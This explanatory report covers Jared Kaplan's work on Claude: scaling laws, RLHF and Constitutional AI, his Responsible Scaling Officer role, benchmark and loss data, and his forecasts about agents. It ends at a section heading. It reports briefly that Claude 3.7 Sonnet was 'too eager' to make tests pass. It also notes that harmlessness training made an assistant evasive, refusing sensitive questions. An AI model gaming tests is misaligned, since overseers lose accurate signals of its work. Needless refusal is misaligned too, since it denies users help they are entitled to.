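# Jared Kaplan's role in developing Anthropic's Claude models

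## Who is Jared Kaplan, and what is his part in Claude?

Jared Kaplan is an American theoretical physicist and the co-founder and chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Kaplan earned his doctorate at Harvard in 2009 with a thesis on holography, an idea from the study of quantum gravity, and has been a professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University since 2012. In 2019 he joined OpenAI as a researcher. There he co-wrote the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3 and worked on Codex, a model for writing code. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to Stephanie Palazzolo in The Information's company profile (2026). They founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Kaplan's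 *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), a submission to the US Senate.

Kaplan's documented part in Claude is the research he published with colleagues before the first Claude model came out, and the formal say over releases he gained in October 2024. His influence on the design of any particular model is much harder to establish.

### The models and how Anthropic trains them

The releases that bear on his record are these:

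- 4 March 2024: Claude 3, a family in three sizes called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus (Haiku followed nine days later).
- 20 June 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- 22 October 2024: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users informally call Claude 3.6 Sonnet. With it came computer use, the ability to work a computer from screenshots by moving the cursor, clicking and typing.
- 24 February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid reasoning model, which can answer at once or first write out a long chain of reasoning. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its programming tool, on the same day.
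- 22 May 2025: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.
- 9 November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest models in Anthropic's *Announcements*.

Training a model like Claude has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. This stage uses most of the data and gives the model its general knowledge, but the resulting model only continues text, so it is as likely to extend a question as to answer it. In the later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers or attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good results to make similar behaviour more likely. Kaplan published influential work on both stages.

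### The 2020 scaling laws

His best-known work is on pretraining and dates from his time at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models on text from web pages, varying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from 768 to 1.5 billion and the data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

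The loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data or computation grew. For computation the curve is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the computation in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations) and C₀ is a constant of roughly 3.1 × 10⁸. The formula assumes plenty of data, a model of the best size for the budget, and small enough batches of text at each training step.

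With one petaflop-day of computation, the formula gives a loss of about 2.66. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which lowers it by about 11% to about 2.37. The typical probability that the model gives to the right next token then rises from about 7% to about 9%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

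The same work also gave a rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data. The best model size grew as the 0.73 power of computation, so with ten times the computation, the model should be about 5.4 times larger and the data only about 1.9 times larger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this rule in the paper known as Chinchilla. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in computation.

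The correction changed the recommendations but not the method, which helps a company decide whether to pay for a very large training run. Researchers first train a series of small, cheap models and plot loss against computation on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line. They extend the line to their planned budget and read off the loss to expect and the model size that should reach it. During the large run, they can compare its loss with the line, and a loss above the line is an early sign of a fault in the data or the code. Kaplan and his colleagues also found that, at a fixed model size, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 made only a slight difference to the loss. A laboratory can therefore skip many expensive comparisons of design at full scale. The line does not show which tasks the finished model will be able to do, because loss measures only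 how well the model predicts text.

The paper's note on contributions credits Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with leading the research, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, with guiding it throughout. McCandlish, Amodei and two more of the ten authors, Tom Brown and Tom Henighan, also went on to work at Anthropic.

### Two papers that shaped Claude's training

In 2022 Kaplan's published work turned to the later stage of training. That April, Yuntao Bai, Kaplan and 29 other authors, nearly all at Anthropic, published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted to turn a pretrained model into an assistant by using people's judgments about which of two answers is better.

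Paid workers held open-ended written conversations with a model of 52 billion parameters. At each turn the model offered two replies. In one set of conversations the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the researchers had examples of what to avoid. The researchers then trained a second model, the preference model, to give every reply a score r such that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is

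P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A one-point lead in the preference model's score corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the assistant wrote replies, the preference model scored them, and training pushed the assistant towards higher scores. The reward also included a penalty that grew as the assistant drifted from its starting point, because training too hard for a high score produces replies that score well but that people would not like. The team repeated the cycle about once a week, collecting new comparisons on the latest assistant.

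The training made small models somewhat worse at standard language tests, while larger models did as well as before or better. It also exposed a conflict between the two goals. An assistant trained heavily to be harmless tended to become evasive and refuse sensitive questions without explaining why.

Bai ran most of the RL experiments, according to the paper's list of contributions. Kaplan is the last author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher, and he and Bai are the corresponding authors.

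*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, which Bai, Kaplan and 49 others published in December 2022, addressed problems including evasiveness, the cost of human labels, and the difficulty of seeing the combined effect of tens of thousands of separate judgments. The team wrote the standards down as a short list of principles, the constitution, and had a model apply them.

The first half of the method uses ordinary training on examples. The researchers took an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, most of them written by a model. They asked the assistant to criticise each reply against a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, then rewrite the reply accordingly. They repeated both steps, drawing a new principle each time, and trained a pretrained model on the rewritten replies together with ordinary helpful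 ones.

The second half uses RL, with a model instead of people judging harm. The newly trained model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. Another model read both along with a principle and answered a multiple-choice question about which was better, and the probabilities it gave the two options became the label. The researchers mixed these labels with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture and used that model's scores as the reward, as in the earlier paper. People who compared the results judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone, and it more often explained its objection to a request. Humans still wrote the principles and supplied every label for helpfulness.

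"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) contains the most specific public evidence of Kaplan's role in Claude's training. Its contribution statement credits him with developing the main ideas, in discussion with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath, and with carrying out some of the first experiments. Bai developed the method further and did most of the experimental work. Anthropic has said that it uses Constitutional AI to train Claude, which makes the connection between Kaplan's ideas and the product unusually clear. Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the 2022 procedure remains in any later model.

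### Chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer

Kaplan has held two offices at Anthropic, and much less is public about his duties in the first, chief science officer. He was already in that role in December 2023, when he signed his Senate statement under that title. As chief science officer, he leads the company's science and is one of its main public voices on research, but it is not clear from the title which technical decisions he is responsible for.

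The second office comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's own rules tying safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic issued the first version in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the protections each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Each tier of protections is called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines the corresponding standards as technical and operational measures for training and deploying models safely. ASL-2 was the tier for the Claude models of 2024. ASL-3 is stricter, and one of its main purposes is to stop people with basic technical training from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Its measures include automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers,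 and stronger defences against theft of the model. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the industry. It now relies more on written arguments about risk than on fixed levels.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out these rules. Anthropic announced Kaplan's appointment to the post on 15 October 2024 (posted on GreaterWrong as *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). He succeeded McCandlish, his collaborator on the scaling laws. Claude 3 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore came out while McCandlish held the post, and the upgraded Sonnet came out a week after Kaplan took over.

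The version of the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the officer these duties among others:

- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy;
- seeing that the work has enough resources;
- receiving reports of possible breaches;
- interpreting the policy where its meaning is open, and proposing changes to it.

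The officer and the chief executive together give final approval to the company's Risk Reports, which are regular published assessments of its models' dangers, and decide on any release or development plans that depend on them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

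As soon as Kaplan took office, one reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that safeguards would now depend on the personal judgment of Amodei and Kaplan instead of tests fixed in advance. Under the 2026 rules, the two men do decide in the ordinary case, but there are some added checks. Staff can report a suspected breach to someone other than the officer, and if the report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among those who receive it.

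Kaplan still held the post in August 2025, when Time magazine profiled him. It is less certain whether he holds it in late 2026, because the current policy keeps the post but describes its holder only as "a designated member of staff".

### What is on record, and who else made Claude

Kaplan and Anthropic's six other co-founders also jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its stock market listing. Those matters do not include the trust's choice of directors. This voting power is not evidence of who designed Anthropic's models.

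Kaplan's authorship, positions and interviews are publicly documented. Anthropic has not published who chose the size, data or training recipe of each Claude model, or who settled disagreements about them. When Kaplan gave an approval that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires from the Responsible Scaling Officer, it shows that he had authority over the release, but not whether he had shaped the model beforehand.

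The credits that exist show that many people shared the work. The Constitutional AI paper names Nicholas Joseph and McCandlish as leaders of pretraining, with help from Brown and Kaplan, and credits Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse with building the core software for RL. Askell, a philosopher, leads the work on Claude's character. Jan Leike, who came from OpenAI in 2024, has co-led research on alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, was in charge of Anthropic's products when Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

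## What made Claude more capable from Claude 3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Claude 3 Opus at least partly because its pretraining was better. The two Sonnets that followed gained almost nothing from pretraining, and Kaplan credits their progress to reinforcement learning (RL). The main evidence is Kaplan's essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which he published on 4 December 2026, 21 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

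### Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The three sizes of Claude 3 offered customers a choice between ability and price. Haiku was the fastest and cheapest, Opus was the most capable, and Sonnet stood between them. All three could take in images as well as text. Anthropic's launch results included three widely used tests:

- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school, university and professional subjects.
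- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Experts in the field agree on the answers, but experts from other fields failed to find them after more than half an hour with full internet access.
- HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions and runs them to see whether they work.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
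| MMLU | 75.2% | 79.0% | 86.8% | 86.4% | 88.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 35.7% | 59.4% |
| HumanEval | 75.9% | 73.0% | 84.9% | 67.0% | 92.0% |

The scores for Claude 3 and GPT-4 come from Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), and those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Anthropic's launch results that June. Opus beat GPT-4 by about 15 points on GPQA but by less than half a point on MMLU. The comparison slightly favors Opus because the GPT-4 scores were old, and Anthropic noted that researchers had got higher ones from a newer version. Opus still scored below experts, who correctly answer between 60% and 80% of the GPQA questions in their own field.

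Opus also did better when it used more computation on each question. Anthropic had it answer every GPQA question 32 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 53.3% to 59.5% (both with five worked examples in the prompt). The same method raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 61% to 73.7%. Anthropic later built on this effect in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then passed Opus on all three tests in June 2024, at a fifth of Opus's price. Anthropic has not published how it trained the model, but the loss figures in Kaplan's essay partly explain the improvement. Pretraining loss fell from 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Sonnet predicted text better than Opus before either went through RL. Under the 2020 scaling law, a fall of that size would take about three times the computation if training methods stayed the same.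 That estimate is rough because Kaplan and his colleagues fitted the law to different text.

A smaller model can reach a lower loss by training on more text, in line with the Chinchilla results, on better text, or with more efficient algorithms. A popular rumour at the time was that Anthropic had also used a larger unreleased model to teach the new Sonnet. Dario Amodei denied this in January 2025, writing that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training and that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The lower loss does not rule out better RL as a further cause of the model's improvement.

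Anthropic published the Claude 3 results under its own name, without individual authors, so they are the company's claims and do not show what Kaplan thought of the models at the time.

### How hybrid reasoning works

Users know the October 2024 upgrade, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, mainly for computer use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, made a larger change to how Claude arrives at an answer.

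A language model writes its answer one token at a time and cannot go back to correct it. With extended thinking, the model first writes out a chain of reasoning, in which it can try an approach, check the result and start again. It predicts each token from the text before it, including this reasoning, so the final answer can use the intermediate results. In standard mode, the same model answers immediately.

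Developers using Anthropic's programming interface choose the mode and set a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens the model can use for thinking. The budget can be as high as the model's output limit of 128,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). Thinking tokens cost the same as answer tokens, $15 per million, so a full budget costs at most $1.92 per reply. A developer can pay that for a difficult proof and switch thinking off for a simple lookup.

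The benefit of extended thinking varied widely between tasks. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 23.3% to 61.3%. Its score rose from 82.2% to 96.2% on a 500-problem version of MATH, and from 68.0% to 78.2% on GPQA Diamond. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, it rose only from 90.8% to 93.2%. Anthropic got the 70.3% it advertised on the coding test SWE-bench Verified without extended thinking, by having the model make several attempts in parallel and choosing the best.

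At the time, OpenAI sold its reasoning models, such as o1, separately from its general model, GPT-4o. Anthropic compared its combined design to the human brain, which handles both quick replies and deep reflection, and wrote that every leading model should be able to reason. It also said that a single model is simpler to use and that the same prompts generally work in both modes. The company published no comparison with a pair of specialised models, so its results do not show whether combining them reduced quality. Alibaba's Qwen team adopted a hybrid design in April 2025 but returned to separate models three months later, saying that separate models gave better quality.

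Anthropic also wrote that it had optimised its reasoning models somewhat less for mathematics and programming contests and more for the tasks businesses use them for. This affects how well the usual benchmarks measure the model's progress, because contest problems make up a good part of them.

### What Kaplan measured

Kaplan wrote his essay in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the company's loss figures in November 2026 and proposed using loss to set shared limits on AI development. Kaplan argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit, and compared it with AECI scores to show why.

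AECI is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. It then looks for the values at which the predicted scores,

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

come closest to the real ones. Models that took different tests can then share a scale. Epoch fixed that scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

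The figures behind Kaplan's charts appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology publication:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its maker's own measure | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

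The three Sonnets differ by 10.5 points on AECI but hardly at all in loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show the same pattern, with a larger spread of 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on AECI.

According to Kaplan, loss describes a model only as it was after pretraining and before RL. If two models have the same loss but one is far more capable, the difference must have arisen later, and Kaplan attributes it to large-scale RL. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concluded a low loss implies a minimum level of capability but no maximum.

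Kaplan cautioned that each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so Claude's 0.279 and GPT-4o's 0.904 do not show that Claude was better at prediction. OpenAI, for instance, uses code from its internal codebase. For the same reason, neither figure is comparable to the losses on the 2020 curve, which were above 2. He also noted that some measurements come from near-final checkpoints, copies of a model saved shortly before training ended. Loss usually drops a little in the last stretch of pretraining, so small differences between models mean little.

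### How far the figures support him

The main point of the comparison within each company is sound. Anthropic measured its three Sonnets the same way and found almost no difference in loss, so better text prediction cannot explain why the last one was so much more capable. OpenAI's models, trained by a different team on different data, show the same pattern. Before Kaplan's essay appeared, Mowshowitz (2026) had similarly concluded from OpenAI's figures, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5.

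It is less certain that RL accounts for the whole gain. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested each Claude model in its best internal configuration, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet presumably means with extended thinking. Of the 10.5 points, 7.6 came with that model. Some of this gain therefore depends on extra computation every time the model answers, although the model probably learned to use that computation well through RL. Separating the two effects would require Anthropic to publish AECI scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off.

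The same table also shows that better pretraining still helped. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both general models without a long reasoning stage, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. OpenAI gained more, about 15 points, from turning to reasoning with o1.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI scaling, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve was partly an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but pointed out that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text. He was also concerned that OpenAI had changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This could distort comparisons with GPT-4 and earlier models, but not the comparison Kaplan relied on most, which begins with GPT-4o.

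Kaplan chose these models to argue against a limit based on loss, and they are the ones that best suit his argument. Over a longer period, though, the loss and capability scores of Anthropic's models moved together. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a loss of 0.237 and an AECI score of 179.4.

### When RL sped up Claude's progress

If RL was so powerful, we might expect Anthropic's progress to have sped up when reasoning models arrived, as the industry's did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The April date fits that explanation only loosely,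 since OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until September 2024.

In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated the trend by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier rate, slightly faster than OpenAI's rate before 2024, until late 2025, when Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggested that large-scale RL for reasoning caused both accelerations and that Anthropic reached it about a year after OpenAI. Others had attributed Anthropic's acceleration to the help its researchers were getting from coding agents.

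Kaplan's figures fit the first half of this account well. The Sonnets gained 10.5 points in the eight months from June 2024 to February 2025, or about 15 points a year. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, or about 24 a year. Anthropic later fitted a linear trend of about 13.6 points a year to its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in line with the company's trend. RL appears to have kept Claude improving at its usual speed while pretraining loss stayed flat. That is an important contribution, but these figures do not show that RL made Claude's progress faster.

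The date of the later acceleration is open to dispute. Anthropic's straight line continues past late 2025, and the first model well above it is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which is about 5.8 points higher. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew a graph of AECI scores made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the graph, the fitted trend jumps suddenly with Mythos and then rises about 1.6 times as steeply as before. Anthropic's line is based on only eight models, too few to date a change of pace to within a few months.

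Kaplan's essay also complicates the second half of nostalgebraist's account, which was written before the essay. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's pretraining loss had fallen from 0.279 to 0.250, a bigger drop than the one between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mythos was also a new and larger class of model. Better pretraining is at least as plausible an explanation for the 2026 jump as a late arrival of RL, and the two may well have happened at the same time.

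### What this leaves of progress through scale

On the day the essay appeared, Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author on the scaling laws, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (about 1.2 million petaflop-days, the unit used in the 2020 paper). Many took far less, and the models below 10²⁶ included some that advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how many operations training takes and that much recent progress came from better algorithms.

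According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes RL, so Anthropic did not lower the number by leaving out that later stage. However, the statement covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded the limit.

Kaplan concluded that algorithms have improved so quickly in recent years that the computation used in a training run is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than the model's loss. 机器之心 reported his view that a developer might stay at the front of the field without any single run above 10²⁶ operations. He added that computation is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because a company also needs it for experiments, synthetic training data and RL.

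This limits what the 2020 scaling law explains but doesn't contradict it. The law assumes that a laboratory's methods stay the same. With better methods, a company can reach any given loss with less computation than the formula predicts. The law also covers only pretraining, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much a model can gain from later training. According to notes on his talk *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan has since said that performance improves predictably with scale in both pretraining and RL. He has not published a formula for Claude's RL comparable to the one from 2020.

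The standstill in pretraining wasn't permanent either. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Anthropic's fell further between April and November 2026 than it had from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

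## What did Kaplan say about Claude as a coder and agent, and was he right?

Kaplan was right that Claude would soon write much better code, use computers more reliably and take on longer jobs. His forecasts were about agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. He was too early in expecting agents to know a company's affairs and take over whole pieces of office work. He made most of his forecasts between October 2024 and June 2025, in interviews and in talks to programmers and company founders, and several had no number or date to test them by.

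### Computer use in October 2024

Anthropic released computer use as an experimental feature for developers. It works as a loop:

1. The developer gives Claude a task in ordinary words and access to a computer.
2. The developer's software takes a screenshot and sends it to Claude.
3. Claude decides on the next action. To click a button, it counts how many pixels across and down the cursor must go, and returns the position.
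4. The software makes the click or types the text, then takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until Claude has finished or given up.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* says that accurate pixel counting was critical. The company trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to others. Claude also retried a step when something blocked it.

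Claude sees the screen as a series of still pictures, so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. It also loses detail on large screens. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives a limit of 1.15 million pixels per image for the Claude 4.6 models, and the system shrinks anything larger. A common 1920 × 1080 screen has about 2.07 million pixels, so an icon 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 15.

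At the launch, Kaplan showed Will Knight of WIRED a recording in which Claude planned a trip with a friend to see the sunrise at the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude opened a browser, looked up a viewing spot and the right time, and made a calendar entry. In a second demonstration, it built a small website, started a web server to test it, and removed faulty code when the user pointed out a problem. Kaplan told Knight that "a new era" was coming in which a model could use all the tools a person uses to get work done.

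Demonstrations like these don't show how often the system fails. While Anthropic was recording its demonstrations, Claude once stopped the screen recording by accident and lost the footage, and another time it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. When the programmer Simon Willison tried the feature on launch day, Claude installed software and queried his blog's database through a web page, but it filled in a Sudoku puzzle with invalid numbers.

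The usual measure of this skill is OSWorld, which Epoch AI describes as a set of 361 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu Linux. A typical task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and a program checks the result. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that Claude scored 14.9% working from screenshots alone, about twice the next-best system's score, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. People generally score 70% to 75%. Claude was failing more than three tasks in four when Kaplan spoke of a new era, so his statement has to be judged as a forecast.

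### The predictions of January 2025

Kaplan set out what he expected from agents during 2025 in an interview with MIT Technology Review that January:

- Computer use would probably improve quickly, and models would handle more complex tasks with it.
- Models would get better at noticing their own mistakes, and at recognising when the stakes were high enough to ask the user.
- Claude would learn about a user's role, writing style and organisation, for example by searching documents and Slack messages.
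- Models would reason at length where it helped and skip it for simple steps such as opening a document.
- Coding assistants would keep improving, because models could now run code, see what went wrong and fix it.
- Safety problems would become more pressing as agents became part of everyday work.

He gave no figures for any of these. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code only six weeks later, and as chief science officer he very likely knew they were coming. His forecasts about coding and reasoning therefore partly described products already under way.

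### Longer tasks and the turn from chatbots

That spring Kaplan talked increasingly about how long a task an AI could complete. In April, on Azeem Azhar's podcast Exponential View, he discussed models that could do work that takes people hours or days. According to the summary of *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030?* (Azhar, 2025), he also expected human-level AI within two to three years, sooner than his earlier estimate of 2030.

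He explained his reasoning in a June talk to young founders at Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. In the talk, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (Kaplan, 2025), he cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI models can do, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every seven months. He put the current limit at hours and thought that tasks of days, weeks and months could follow over the next few years.

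An audience member asked why task length should grow exponentially when the scaling laws show much slower gains. Kaplan said he didn't know, but suggested that the ability to correct mistakes might explain it. To see how it could, suppose a model makes one task-ruining mistake per hour of work and catches 80% of them. On average, it then misses one every five hours. If it catches 90%, it misses one only every ten hours, so a modest improvement in self-correction doubles the length of task it can finish.

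Kaplan also said that models still lacked the knowledge of an organisation that an employee builds up over years, and a memory of their progress on a long task. Claude 4 had begun to address memory by saving notes to files and reading them back later. Models also needed better training signals for work that is hard to grade. RL works well for code and mathematics, he said, because it is clear whether an answer is correct, but a good joke or good taste in research is much harder to reward. He proposed having a second AI model supervise the first and comment on its work along the way, which he said Anthropic was already doing to some extent.

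Asked about reasoning at a TechCrunch event the same month, Kaplan said that giving a model more computation while it answers, known as test-time computation, was an obvious way to get better results on hard problems. But he thought the ability to act might matter even more, because people seldom stop to think for an hour and more often try something and see what happens. TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents* (2025) also quotes him as saying that RL was "much less fully tapped" than pretraining. He said that pretraining data would eventually run short.

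CNBC attributed a stronger claim about the company's direction to Kaplan in its report on the Claude 4 launch in May 2025, which NBC Miami also ran as *Anthropic launches Claude 4, its most powerful AI model yet*. The report said Anthropic had stopped investing in chatbots at the end of 2024 to concentrate on complex tasks such as research and coding. The wording is the reporter's, not a quotation from Kaplan.

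What Kaplan said two weeks later partly supports the report. When the TechCrunch interviewer asked about a move away from chatbots, he did not dispute it. He said that asking a question and getting an answer felt "very limiting" and was not the company's focus. But he presented this as the plan from the start, and Anthropic had released computer use before the end of 2024. The company also kept developing its chat service. In February 2025 it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet on every plan, including the free one, and extended its GitHub integration to all plans. It is fair to say that Anthropic moved its research effort towards agents, but "stopped investing in chatbots" overstates the change.

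### Claude as a coder

The clearest record of Claude's progress in coding is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a user's description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code to resolve it. The benchmark then runs tests the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the original code and must now pass, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

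| Model | Date | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% |

The scores up to Claude 4 are Anthropic's own, and at least those are for a single attempt per problem. The last score comes from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' documents. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 63.7% on the 489 problems that ran on its systems. Counting the other 11 as failures gives the 62.3% in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% with multiple attempts, and comparing Claude 4's score with that one would make a gain of about 10 points look like 2.

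The October 2024 upgrade solved 78 more of the 500 problems than its predecessor, but its AECI score rose by only about 3 points. Anthropic had evidently improved coding much more than general ability. The upgrade also scored higher on TAU-bench, which tests whether an agent can serve customers by using a company's tools, rising from 62.6% to 69.2% on retail tasks and from 36.0% to 46.0% on airline tasks.

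SWE-bench is a limited measure of a programmer's work. Its projects are public, so a model may have seen some of the fixes in training. A change can also pass every test and still be badly written. Kaplan said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been "a little bit too eager" to make tests pass.

Claude Code let the model use these skills in developers' projects. It began as an internal tool for Anthropic's engineers and researchers, and the company released it as a limited research preview alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer types a request in a terminal, a text window for giving a computer commands. Claude Code can then search the project, edit files, write and run tests, and send the finished change to GitHub. In early testing, it completed some tasks in one pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic said it wanted to learn how developers used Claude for coding so it could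 improve later models.

Kaplan told the TechCrunch audience that Anthropic published the tool partly to show how much agents could do, and that some people were using it almost like an operating system. He described it as the company's work and claimed no personal part in building it. He told CNBC that the Claude 4 models were "much, much stronger as agents and as coders" and that testers had refused to give them up when the developers wanted them back for more work.

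### How the predictions stand in late 2026

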